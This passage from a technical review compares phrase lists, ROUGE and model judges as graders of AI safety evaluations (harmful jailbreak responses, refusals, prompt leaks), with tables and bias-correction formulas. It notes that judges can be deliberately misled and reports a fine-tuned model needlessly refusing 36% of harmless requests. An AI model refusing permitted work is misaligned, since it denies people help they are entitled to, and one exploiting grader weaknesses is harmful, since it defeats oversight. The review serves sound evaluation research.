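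Longer wording made little difference, although judges are commonly believed to reward length. Earlier studies often lengthened answers by adding content, which may have made them better as well as longer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three judges whose biases partly cancelled. The panel was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. They chose the three judges after seeing each one's biases in the same tests, so the panel might do less well on new data.

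Apologies mislead a phrase list even more than they mislead model judges, because a listed apology always decides the verdict. Order can't affect a rule or a judge that scores one response at a time, which is how evaluators usually detect leaks and refusals. Length was a smaller problem for these judges than it is for ROUGE-L recall, which a long reply can raise by accident.

Newer judges have improved unevenly. In 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, which covered general quality rather than safety, answer length had almost no correlation with any of the 21 judges' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often, while GPT-5.4 was 8.3 percentage points away from an even split. The tests did not cover the effect of apologies. People can also mislead judges on purpose, so a judge may be less accurate when someone has a reason to deceive it than it is on ordinary outputs.

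### One set of responses, several graders

Another kind of controlled test keeps the responses fixed and changes only the grader. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four graders the same 596 responses to harmful requests and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of three annotators. Based on the published scores, the majority considered about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful. The last two columns are calculated from the same scores.

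| Grader | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Measured rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 18 | 3% |

The three model judges were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. An evaluator who used Qwen2.5-3B would conclude that the models being tested almost never gave harmful help. That judge agreed with people on 57% of responses, hardly better than the 55% for a grader that flags nothing.

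Gao ran these small models in compressed form, with a single prompt and no tuning, so the results don't show how current frontier judges would perform. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers had assembled these responses to validate it.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a phrase list, which Gao did not do. They applied eight graders to 1,040 responses that two older Llama models gave to harmful requests. One of the researchers, using written criteria, labelled 48 of the responses as successful attempts to obtain harmful content. The phrase list counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Three of the kappas below are calculated from the published errors.

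| Grader | Successes missed (of 48) | False successes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | – | – | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 (calculated) |
| **Phrase list** | 7 | 27 | 0.69 (calculated) |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 (calculated) |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, counting 3 and above | – | – | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, counting only 5 | – | – | 0.31 |
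| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

The phrase list did about as well as GPT-4o's five-point scale with the lenient cutoff, and much better than the same scale with the strict cutoff. Those two rows use the same GPT-4o scores, so the cutoff alone accounts for the drop from 0.65 to 0.31. GPT-4o beat the list when it was given a yes-or-no question and stated criteria. With only 48 successes and one annotator, the small gaps in the middle of the table mean little.

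Most of the list's errors were false successes. When a model answered a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, the list counted a success because the response contained no refusal. OpenAI Moderation, a trained classifier that is given only the response, often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Of its 34 false alarms on Llama 3's responses, the phrase list correctly classified 32 as refusals. A rule that searched for dangerous words would probably fail in the same way.

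### Outputs unlike the validation data

Developers usually validate a safety judge once and publish its accuracy, and other researchers then use it on different models and requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges perform when the outputs change. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 outputs, covering 100 harmful requests, four answering models and five ways of eliciting a harmful response. They reported individual results for four judges, three of which scored between 51% and 59% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The judges were mostly trained safety classifiers rather than general models following a prompt.

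The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of conditions. When the researchers put the harmful requests to the models directly, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the decision threshold did not help much. For JailJudge, another judge, the probability of scoring a random harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one (0.50 if guessing) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers had elicited the outputs.

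Schwinn and colleagues' choice of outputs makes these figures look worse than the judges' ordinary performance. To save annotators' time, they labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and every harmless output that remained was one that the other judge had wrongly flagged.

Suppose the first judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A second judge that makes the same mistakes is right on 90% of all outputs. But it flags everything in the filtered sample, so if half of that sample is harmless, its accuracy there is 50%. Low accuracy in this study therefore doesn't show that the judges are no better than chance in general. The differences between models and requests are better evidence that accuracy doesn't transfer, though the filter may have affected some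 conditions more than others.

The same judges did much better elsewhere. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's responses. Llama Guard 3, another judge in the March study, agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), with a kappa of 0.90. All five of its errors were harmless responses that it counted as compliance.

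Judges' errors vary with the subject of the request, even in an unfiltered sample. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those involved misinformation. More recent graders show a similar pattern. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automatic evaluators and tested them on 600 outputs, including some from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combined evaluators agreed with people on 89% of the outputs, but missed 33% of the harmful ones in biology and 11% in cybersecurity.

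Phrase lists can also fail when the model changes, because they depend on how a model words its refusals. Kashif and colleagues' list, for example, missed twenty refusals because of a curly apostrophe. A string rule that searches for a known secret is less likely to fail this way, because the answering model's style doesn't matter as long as it outputs the secret verbatim.

### What a judge has to see

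Some judges fail because they lack the material they need to find the error. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge and its basic instructions the same and varied what else it was given. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't give the cost. The reply sounds careful, and a judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range per square foot.

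On 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was less accurate without the source than Gemini was with it. Newer models will probably also do poorly without the source, except where they learned the relevant facts in training.

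A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when given the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms. But giving the judge an unrelated document of similar length increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

A correct reference answer can help or harm, depending on the task. The balanced accuracies below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

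| Material shown with the output | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Reference answer | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Source | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Source and reference answer | 0.62 | 0.90 |

An article can have many accurate summaries. The judge appeared to treat the reference summary as the standard and flagged sentences that the article supported but the reference didn't include. ROUGE has the same weakness. A reference is useful to both kinds of grader when only one answer is correct.

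For leak detection, the equivalent of the source is the secret itself, which GPT-4 had in the Salesforce comparison. If the secret were missing, an evaluator using ROUGE-L would notice at once because the metric can't run without it, but a model judge would still return a verdict.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a checker built around a small model that decides whether one text follows from another. The model writes no text, but it is trained, so the checker is not a lexical metric. On answers based on retrieved documents, the checker found 93% of errors, compared with 92% for the judge that was given the source, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. It flagged nearly all summaries that paraphrased their source, including 92% of the correct ones.

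Missing material did more damage when a model acted on the judge's verdicts. Kumar and colleagues asked models to revise responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit, and used a program to count how many the revisions met.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
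| A request to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| The program's list of failed requirements | 90% |

The judge that saw only the response often flagged things that were already right, and the models broke these while trying to fix them. The program's list worked best because it contained only real failures, but such a list is possible only when code can check every requirement.

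## Ranking models: when a crude metric orders them correctly

An evaluator often only needs to know which of several models leaks or refuses most. A grader that is unreliable on single outputs can still identify that model if it errs about equally often on every model. Contains match came close to this in the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, although its Scott's pi was only 0.64.

Thakur and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each grader's ranking of the nine models with the human ranking. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Contains match scored 0.99, GPT-4 Turbo 0.98, Llama 3 70B 0.93, Llama 3 8B 0.86 and exact match 0.67. Each figure is an average over five random subsets of six models. The table lists the percentage of answers accepted for all nine models, and also shows each metric's score divided by the human score.

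| Model | People | Contains match | Ratio to people | Exact match | Ratio to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 70.00 | 0.77 | 58.25 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.75 | 68.00 | 0.81 | 63.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.75 | 60.00 | 0.82 | 56.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.25 | 59.50 | 0.82 | 36.25 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.75 | 57.25 | 0.80 | 59.50 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.50 | 50.75 | 0.81 | 46.75 | 0.75 |
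| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.75 | 44.00 | 0.72 | 20.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.50 | 46.25 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56.00 | 39.00 | 0.70 | 24.00 | 0.43 |

(One of the two figures for Mistral 7B must be wrong, because any answer that passes exact match also passes contains match.)

Contains match understated every model's score by 10 to 22 points, but it swapped only one pair in the ranking of nine models, Mistral 7B instruct and Llama 2 13B chat, for a rank correlation of 0.98. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, swapped two pairs, for a correlation of 0.97. Llama 3 70B, also as a judge, put the models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo, so the gap between their published correlations must come from the random subsets.

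The test covers only nine models, and some of them are almost tied. The human scores in third, fourth and fifth place are half a point apart, which is two questions out of 400. A score near 72% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a new set of questions could easily change the order of these three. Contains match ordered them correctly, partly by luck, but swapped two models that were further apart, at 4.25 points. The best and worst models differ by more than 35 points, a gap that almost any grader would detect. The test therefore shows that contains match can order clearly different models, but not that it ranks them better than GPT-4 Turbo.

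Exact match did worse because its errors depended on the model. It accepted most of the correct answers from the four base models, which were not trained for conversation, but far fewer from the chat models, which presumably put other words around the answer. It accepted only one of 400 answers from Llama 2 13B chat, while people accepted 226.

### The measured rate

A short formula explains both results. Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs truly belong to the class sought. A grader with recall r correctly flags a share rp of all outputs. It also flags a share f of the remaining outputs by mistake (the false-alarm rate, or 1 − specificity), which adds f(1 − p). The measured rate m is therefore

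m = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p.

If a metric's recall r and false positive rate f are the same for two models, the gap between their measured rates is (r − f) times the true gap. As long as r exceeds f, the model with the higher true rate also gets the higher measured rate, however low the recall is. Random errors on individual outputs mostly average out over a few hundred outputs.

The measured gap between models is smaller than the true gap, however. If r − f (recall minus the false positive rate) is 0.5, a true difference of 4 points appears as 2 points, and an evaluator needs roughly four times as many outputs to detect it. Since r − f equals recall + specificity − 1, it rises with balanced accuracy.

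For contains match on trivia, f is probably close to zero, so m is roughly rp and the ratios in the table approximate the metric's recall. These ratios range from 0.70 to 0.82, while those for exact match range from 0.00 to 0.83.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The formula shows that the measured and true rates are equal at f / (1 − r + f), which is 33% for a grader with a recall (r) of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate (f) of 0.05. With that grader, a model that leaks in 1% of outputs has a measured rate of 5.9%.

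At such low rates most flags are false alarms, so the ranking depends mainly on the false-alarm rate f. Suppose a second model leaks twice as often, in 2% of outputs, but its ordinary replies trigger false alarms only 3% of the time. Its measured rate is 4.7%, so it appears safer than the first.

### How the order reverses

For more common behaviour, such as refusal, differences in recall between models matter more. Model A refuses 40% of requests, nearly always in stock phrases, so a phrase list has a recall of 0.9 on its responses. Model B refuses 50% in more varied wording, so the list's recall is 0.6. The false-alarm rate is 0.05 for both.

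- Model A: m = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.39
- Model B: m = 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.325

By the phrase list, A refuses more often than B, although B actually refuses more often. B's recall r is 0.6, but any value below 0.73 would reverse the order. When the false-positive rate f is the same for both models, the list ranks them correctly only if the relative drop in r − f from A to B is smaller than the relative gap between their true refusal rates. Here A's true rate is 80% of B's, so r − f for B must stay above 80% of its value for A.

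Contains match put only one pair of models in the wrong order, and that error fits this rule. People gave Llama 2 13B chat 93% of the score they gave Mistral 7B instruct, but contains match had about 12% lower recall on Mistral's answers than on Llama's, so it ranked Llama higher.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, estimating r and f from outputs that people have labelled. In the refusal example, it gives 0.34 / 0.85 = 40% for A and 0.275 / 0.55 = 50% for B, which are the correct rates.

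This works only with a separate value of r for each model. An evaluator who measured the phrase list's errors on A alone and used them for both models would get 40% for A and 32% for B. A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it scales and shifts all the measured rates in the same way. Here it widens the false gap from 6.5 to 7.6 points.

Model judges have the same problem. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives r − f for each judge.

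| Subject | Judge | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones when judging Gemma's biology answers, and the 95% interval for its score of 0.09 includes zero. When the same correction was applied to both models, a biology comparison gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could leave a larger error than no correction.

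### The price of correcting each model separately

Correcting each model separately requires human labels for every model, and dividing by r − f magnifies any uncertainty from those labels. Suppose an evaluator labels 200 random responses each from A and B, and the phrase list grades so many others that the measured rates are practically exact. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the corrected gap of 10 points a margin of error of about 10.4 points. Comparing the refusal rates in the labelled responses alone gives a margin of 9.7 points, so using the phrase list does not make the estimate more precise.

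A more accurate grader would make the effort worthwhile. If its recall were 0.95 and its false-alarm rate 0.02 on both models, the same 400 labels would reduce the margin to about 3.8 points.

PPI++, one of the alternatives Fiedler tested, avoids the division. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled outputs and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's rates on the full set and on the labelled set. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is less informative. PPI++ stayed reliable in simulations where the shared correction failed, though it too normally needs labels for each model.

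Corrected rates can also be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula gives a negative rate whenever m is smaller than the estimated f, and the specificity estimate for MovieLens came from only three labelled items that were truly missing from the catalogue.

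If the grader flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects where the judge's measured rate was zero. Measured rates can't rank two models that both score zero, whatever their true rates.

### Law exams and air traffic control

Two studies from 2026 compared several lexical metrics and a judge with human ratings. Neither is about safety evaluation in the sense used here.

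In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI systems on German law exams that require a full written solution to a case. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing whether a person, an AI system or the two together had written it. Their average grade correlated at 0.76 with the scores from the model judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The correlation was 0.72 for METEOR, which matches single words and takes account of their order, 0.70 for BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference, and 0.68 for ROUGE. It was only 0.32 for similarity between sentence embeddings.

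With 45 solutions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.51 to 0.82, so the judge's lead could be due to chance. These correlations are also across individual solutions rather than AI systems. Each system contributed at most two solutions to the human-graded sample, too few to rank the systems by human grades.

Nagl and colleagues could therefore compare the metrics' rankings only with the judge's. On the 15 cases written for the benchmark, the rank correlation with the judge was 0.88 for ROUGE, 0.83 for BERTScore, 0.69 for BLEU and 0.63 for METEOR. METEOR had the lowest correlation of the four, although its scores had agreed best with people's on single solutions.

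Answer length may explain BLEU's ranking. On the 581 cases taken from a law journal, BLEU put the systems in almost the same order as their average answer length, with one neighbouring pair swapped and a tie in last place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,800 words, and came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the judge ranked first, wrote about 1,560 words and came sixth. BLEU penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference, so a concise system loses points on every case, and averaging over more cases doesn't remove the penalty. Length probably also increased the metrics' correlations with the human grades, which weakened but did not vanish when Nagl and colleagues controlled for it.

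Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller on a recorded flight around San Francisco. They compared each reply with what the real controller had said, and an expert rated 180 of the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman correlations with those ratings.

| Grader | Single replies | Averages for nine models |
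|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| BLEU-1 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Apart from the judge, ROUGE-L and TF-IDF were the only automatic measures that followed the expert's ratings. TF-IDF gives extra weight to distinctive words, such as radio frequencies and place names. BLEU-1 also measures word overlap but did not follow the ratings at all, so measuring overlap was not enough by itself.

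Both metrics look far better on the averages than on single replies, as the formula predicts, but the sample makes the averages hard to interpret. For every model, the expert rated ten replies that the judge had scored highly, five it had scored in the middle and five it had scored poorly. The weakest model contributed as many good replies as the strongest, so the expert's averages don't show which model was the better controller. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend ROUGE-L for choosing between models because of a rank correlation of 0.93 over a much larger sample, but that figure measures agreement with the judge.

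The expert also saw the judge's scores while rating, which probably raised the judge's correlations more than the metrics'. This probably doesn't explain all of the judge's lead on single replies, because that lead is large.

### What a shared reference answer does

The reviewers in the law study graded against the same reference solution that the metrics used. German exam solutions also follow a fixed pattern in which the candidate names the legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and states the result. Good solutions therefore cite the same statutes and repeat many of the same phrases, so reviewers checking for the reference's points will tend to agree with a metric based on matching words.

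Nagl and colleagues checked whether the judge favoured text that resembled the reference, and found that it graded solutions with high overlap lower than the human reviewers did. That rules out one explanation for the metrics' success, but the reviewers may still have relied on the reference. If so, a sound solution that took an unusual approach could score poorly with both the reviewers and the metrics, and the correlation between them would look just as strong.

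Controllers' replies share even more fixed wording, some of which is unrelated to quality. One model told an aircraft that was still in the air to taxi. The expert gave the reply 2 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.39, mostly because it repeated the aircraft's call sign. The best model averaged only 0.31 in its best configuration. Credit for the call sign makes a single reply's score misleading, but it distorts a ranking less if all the models repeat call signs about equally often, because it then raises every average by a similar amount, much as a constant false-alarm rate does.

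A change of style can break that balance. When Ghazanfari and colleagues added a transcript of another flight to the prompt, ROUGE-L rose for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average. The judge's overall rating rose by only 0.04 on the five-point scale, which could easily be chance. The ROUGE-L gain may only mean that the longer prompt made the models sound more like controllers. A phrase list could similarly mislead an evaluator comparing a model before and after further training, if the training changes how the model words its refusals.

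## Which properties of a task favour a lexical metric

A lexical metric can combine high recall with high specificity only if the wording it looks for reveals what people are judging. A model judge isn't limited to wording, but it may be too weak for the task or follow the wrong instructions. The results so far suggest five properties that help a lexical metric match or beat a judge:

- The label is a fact about the wording. Whether an output contains a certain 16-character code is such a fact, while whether an answer is true is not.
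- The evaluator has a complete reference text, such as the secret prompt itself.
- The outputs that count take few forms. Refusals take many, and even "can't" comes with two kinds of apostrophe, as Kashif and colleagues discovered.
- The judge has a handicap. It may be a weak model, decline to grade, or apply a different definition from the human annotators.
- True cases are rare, and the lexical metric raises fewer false alarms than the judge.

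Two online-shopping tasks show how much the wording matters. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) gave both to GPT-4o mini. The first was to decide whether listings from two shops described the same product. Shrestha compared the model with a rule that divided the number of words the two product names shared by the number of distinct words across both names, and declared a match at 0.2 or more. On 2,194 pairs, the rule had an F1 score of 0.950 and the model 0.948.

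The two graders tied but made different mistakes. Only the rule was right on 67 pairs, mostly where the products shared a model number but had different descriptions. Only the model was right on 64, often because it interpreted an abbreviation correctly. The test was easy for the rule because Shrestha paired non-matching products at random and chose the threshold on the same data.

The second task was to find listings with the wrong manufacturer. The rule flagged every listing whose title did not contain the manufacturer's name. It caught all the errors but also flagged correct listings such as "ZoneAlarm Anti-Spyware", which is made by Zone Labs. Its balanced accuracy, calculated from the published scores, was 0.63, compared with 0.84 for the model, which could use background knowledge about brands.

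A capable grader can fail completely if it is designed to detect something other than what the task measures. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B refused the harmless requests in XSTest. Their phrase list gave a refusal rate of 36.0%, while Llama Guard 3 gave 0.0% because it is designed to detect unsafe content, and a needless refusal is safe. For the original Gemma model, which had not learned to refuse in stock phrases, the phrase list gave 0.4% and Llama Guard 3 gave 3.2%. No humans labelled these responses, so the exact refusal rates are unknown.

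### The break-even condition

A lexical metric beats a judge on balanced accuracy when

rule's recall + rule's specificity > judge's recall + judge's specificity.

The right-hand side is twice the judge's balanced accuracy, B. If the rule's specificity is s, its recall must therefore exceed 2B − s.

In the first turn of *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, the overlap rule had a specificity of 0.84 and GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The rule needed a recall above

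2 × 0.82 − 0.84 = 0.80.

The rule's actual recall was 1.0. If it caught every near-verbatim leak and missed every paraphrased one, it would stay ahead of GPT-4 until paraphrases made up a fifth of all leaks. That margin is narrow in a sample this small, since a fifth of about 21 leaks is only four.

This calculation assumes that GPT-4 detects paraphrased leaks as well as copied ones. If GPT-4 found only half of the paraphrased leaks, the rule would outperform it until paraphrases made up about 29% of leaks.

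The rule can't beat a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.95. Its specificity is 0.84, so its own balanced accuracy would be only 0.92 even if it caught every leak. If fewer false alarms raised its specificity to 0.98, it would beat the judge as long as it missed fewer than 8% of leaks.

Phrase lists for refusals often fall well short of the recall they need to match a model judge. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 strings on 200 responses from 32 models. The list had a specificity of 0.96 but found only 53 of the 94 refusals, a recall of 0.56. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect language. The trained classifier from SORRY-Bench had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the same responses, which the list could have matched with a recall of 0.84. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the classifier and 0.54 for the list. Phrase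 lists had earlier reached a kappa of 0.80 on XSTest, in a test by Joad and colleagues, but only 0.37 on SORRY-Bench, so their performance depends heavily on how well the list fits the material.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so a low base rate doesn't change the break-even condition, but it does change the total number of errors. At the error rates measured in *AgentLeak*, for example, on 10,000 segments containing 100 leaks, pattern matching would make 92 errors, all missed leaks, while the judge would make about 621, nearly all false alarms. Pattern matching makes fewer errors than the judge whenever leaks make up less than about 7% of segments, although it misses nearly all the leaks. This is an advantage only if a false alarm is about as bad as a missed leak.

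### Factual correctness

ROUGE is a poor measure of whether an answer is true. Hallucination detection researchers try to predict which of a model's answers are wrong, often from signs of the model's uncertainty. To test a method, they need to know which answers are wrong, and many use ROUGE to label them.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 200 answers by Mistral 7B to questions people had typed into Google. The first, ROUGE-L F1, counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3 against the reference. The second, GPT-4o mini, saw the question, the reference and the answer. The paper reports rates rather than counts, but the counts below reproduce all of its rates.

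| Grader | Wrong answers caught (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 24 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 67 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

ROUGE caught as many wrong answers as the judge, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. The most common reason was length. For example, the model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813", which was the entire reference answer. Only one word matches, so the F1 score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15. With a one-word reference, no reply longer than five words can pass.

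A better rule would have avoided some of these errors. Contains match accepts the sentence about 1813 and rejects "23 episodes" where the reference is "24 episodes", a wrong answer that ROUGE accepts with a score of 0.5. But no rule that compares words with the reference would accept "elevation" in place of "relief" as something a topographic map shows.

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither grader's scores describe its performance on ordinary answers. But the graders also differed widely on the full set of 3,610 questions, where ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers and the judge accepted 39.0%.

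The same study offers some evidence that lexical metrics do better when outputs take few forms. When the researchers put five examples of very short answers in the prompt, the gap between ROUGE's and the judge's accuracy scores narrowed for both models on all three question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Google questions, the gap fell from 19 points to 1. ROUGE also agreed better with the judge on individual answers. This part had no human labels, so it shows only that the two graders' results became more alike.

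ROUGE's errors affected research that relied on it. One detection method uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it wrote. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, this method's chance of ranking a random wrong answer above a random correct one was 0.85 when ROUGE supplied the labels and 0.58 when the judge did. (The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%.) Counting the words in an answer scored 0.93 with ROUGE's labels, better than any detection method, but only 0.63 with the judge's, which shows that ROUGE's labels largely reflected length.

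### The reported cases against the properties

The table applies a simple prediction to the cases with human labels. A lexical metric should match or beat the judge if wording decides the label, the reference is complete and the outputs take few forms. It should also do so if the judge has a handicap. Otherwise the judge should win. Outcomes are measured by balanced accuracy or chance-corrected agreement, so the table leaves out the base rate.

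| Task | Judge | Wording decides | Complete reference | Few forms | Judge's handicap | Better grader | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked prompts, Salesforce study | GPT-4 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Definition | Rule | Holds |
| Verbatim memorization | None compared | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Unknown | Untested |
| Private facts, *AgentLeak* | Model judge | No | No | No | None | Judge | Holds |
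| Unlearned facts, Singh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Partly | No | None | Judge | Holds |
| Trivia, Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | No | Partly | Yes | None | Judge | Holds |
| Trivia, Thakur and colleagues | Gemma 2B | No | Partly | Yes | Weak | Rule | Holds |
| Refusals, Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | No | No | None | Judge | Holds |
| Refusals, Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reasoning first | No | No | No | Declined to grade | Rule | Holds |
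| Refusals, Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B, verdict only | No | No | No | Weak | Judge | **Fails** |
| Refusals, Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, reasoning first | No | No | No | None | Rule | **Fails** |
| Noncompliance, Glass and Miron | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | No | No | Definition | Judge | **Fails** |
| Harmful answers, Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o, yes or no | No | No | No | None | Judge | Holds |
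| Harmful answers, Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o, top score only | No | No | No | Definition | Rule | Holds |
| Refusals, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | GPT-4o | No | No | No | None | Judge | Holds |
| Correct answers, *The Illusion of Progress* | GPT-4o mini | No | Partly | No | None | Judge | Holds |
| Matching products, Shrestha | GPT-4o mini | Mostly | Yes | Yes | None | Tie | Holds |
| Wrong brands, Shrestha | GPT-4o mini | No | Partly | No | None | Judge | Holds |

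The prediction is right in 13 of the 16 tested cases. Always betting on the judge would be right in 10.

A judge's weakness helps a lexical metric only if the metric does not have a greater one, which explains two of the failures. Mistral-7B is a weak judge by current standards, but the phrase list fitted SORRY-Bench's definition of refusal even worse. On the OpenOrca responses, both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the phrase lists used a narrower definition of noncompliance than the annotators did.

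Llama-3-70B's failure is more troubling because nothing about the model or the task suggested that asking it to reason first would halve its score. An evaluator can notice when a judge declines to grade, and can compare the judge's instructions with the annotators' codebook, but can find this kind of failure only by checking the judge against human labels.

The table is not a fair test of the properties, because they were chosen after the results were known. Some entries are debatable, and several rows come from the same study. The most interesting claim, that a lexical metric can perform about as well as a capable judge when wording decides the label, is based on only two rows. In one, GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, and in the other, the two methods tied on a shopping task.

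### Old judges and poor prompts

A simpler explanation is that lexical metrics outperformed the judges because the judges were old or badly instructed. In all five cases where the lexical metric did better, the judge was a model from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's leak-detection prompt did not match the annotators' definition of a leak, and GPT-4 had to give its verdict in the first line, before any reasoning.

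Several newer judges have done well on related tasks. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), which studies how much sensitive information a model should disclose to different users, the judge matched the human consensus about leaks on 29 of 30 responses. With so few responses, the 95% interval runs from 83% to 99%. GPT-5.5 also judged refusals well when Li and colleagues gave it the annotators' codebook.

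Newer judges are not always better, however. The 2026 judge that Pulipaka and colleagues used to detect inappropriate disclosures had a precision of only 0.68. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared judges on 1,994 items with three human labels each. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, reached a kappa of 0.80, about the same as the average kappa between two human labellers. Claude Sonnet 4, released a year later, reached 0.77.

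Better prompts are also hard to recognize without a large test. Shrestha tried to correct GPT-4o mini's errors on product matching by telling it to prioritize shared model numbers. On a small trial set, the new prompt fixed 28 of 67 errors and caused an error in only one of 50 control cases, but on all 2,194 pairs it lowered F1 from 0.948 to 0.914.

The original prompt was right on about 2,086 pairs. If the new prompt got one in 50 of those wrong, it would create about 42 new errors, more than the 28 it fixed. That rate is based on a single case in the trial, which is too few for a reliable estimate, but it shows why a trial made up mostly of known errors makes a new prompt look better than it is.

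### Labels that depend on wording

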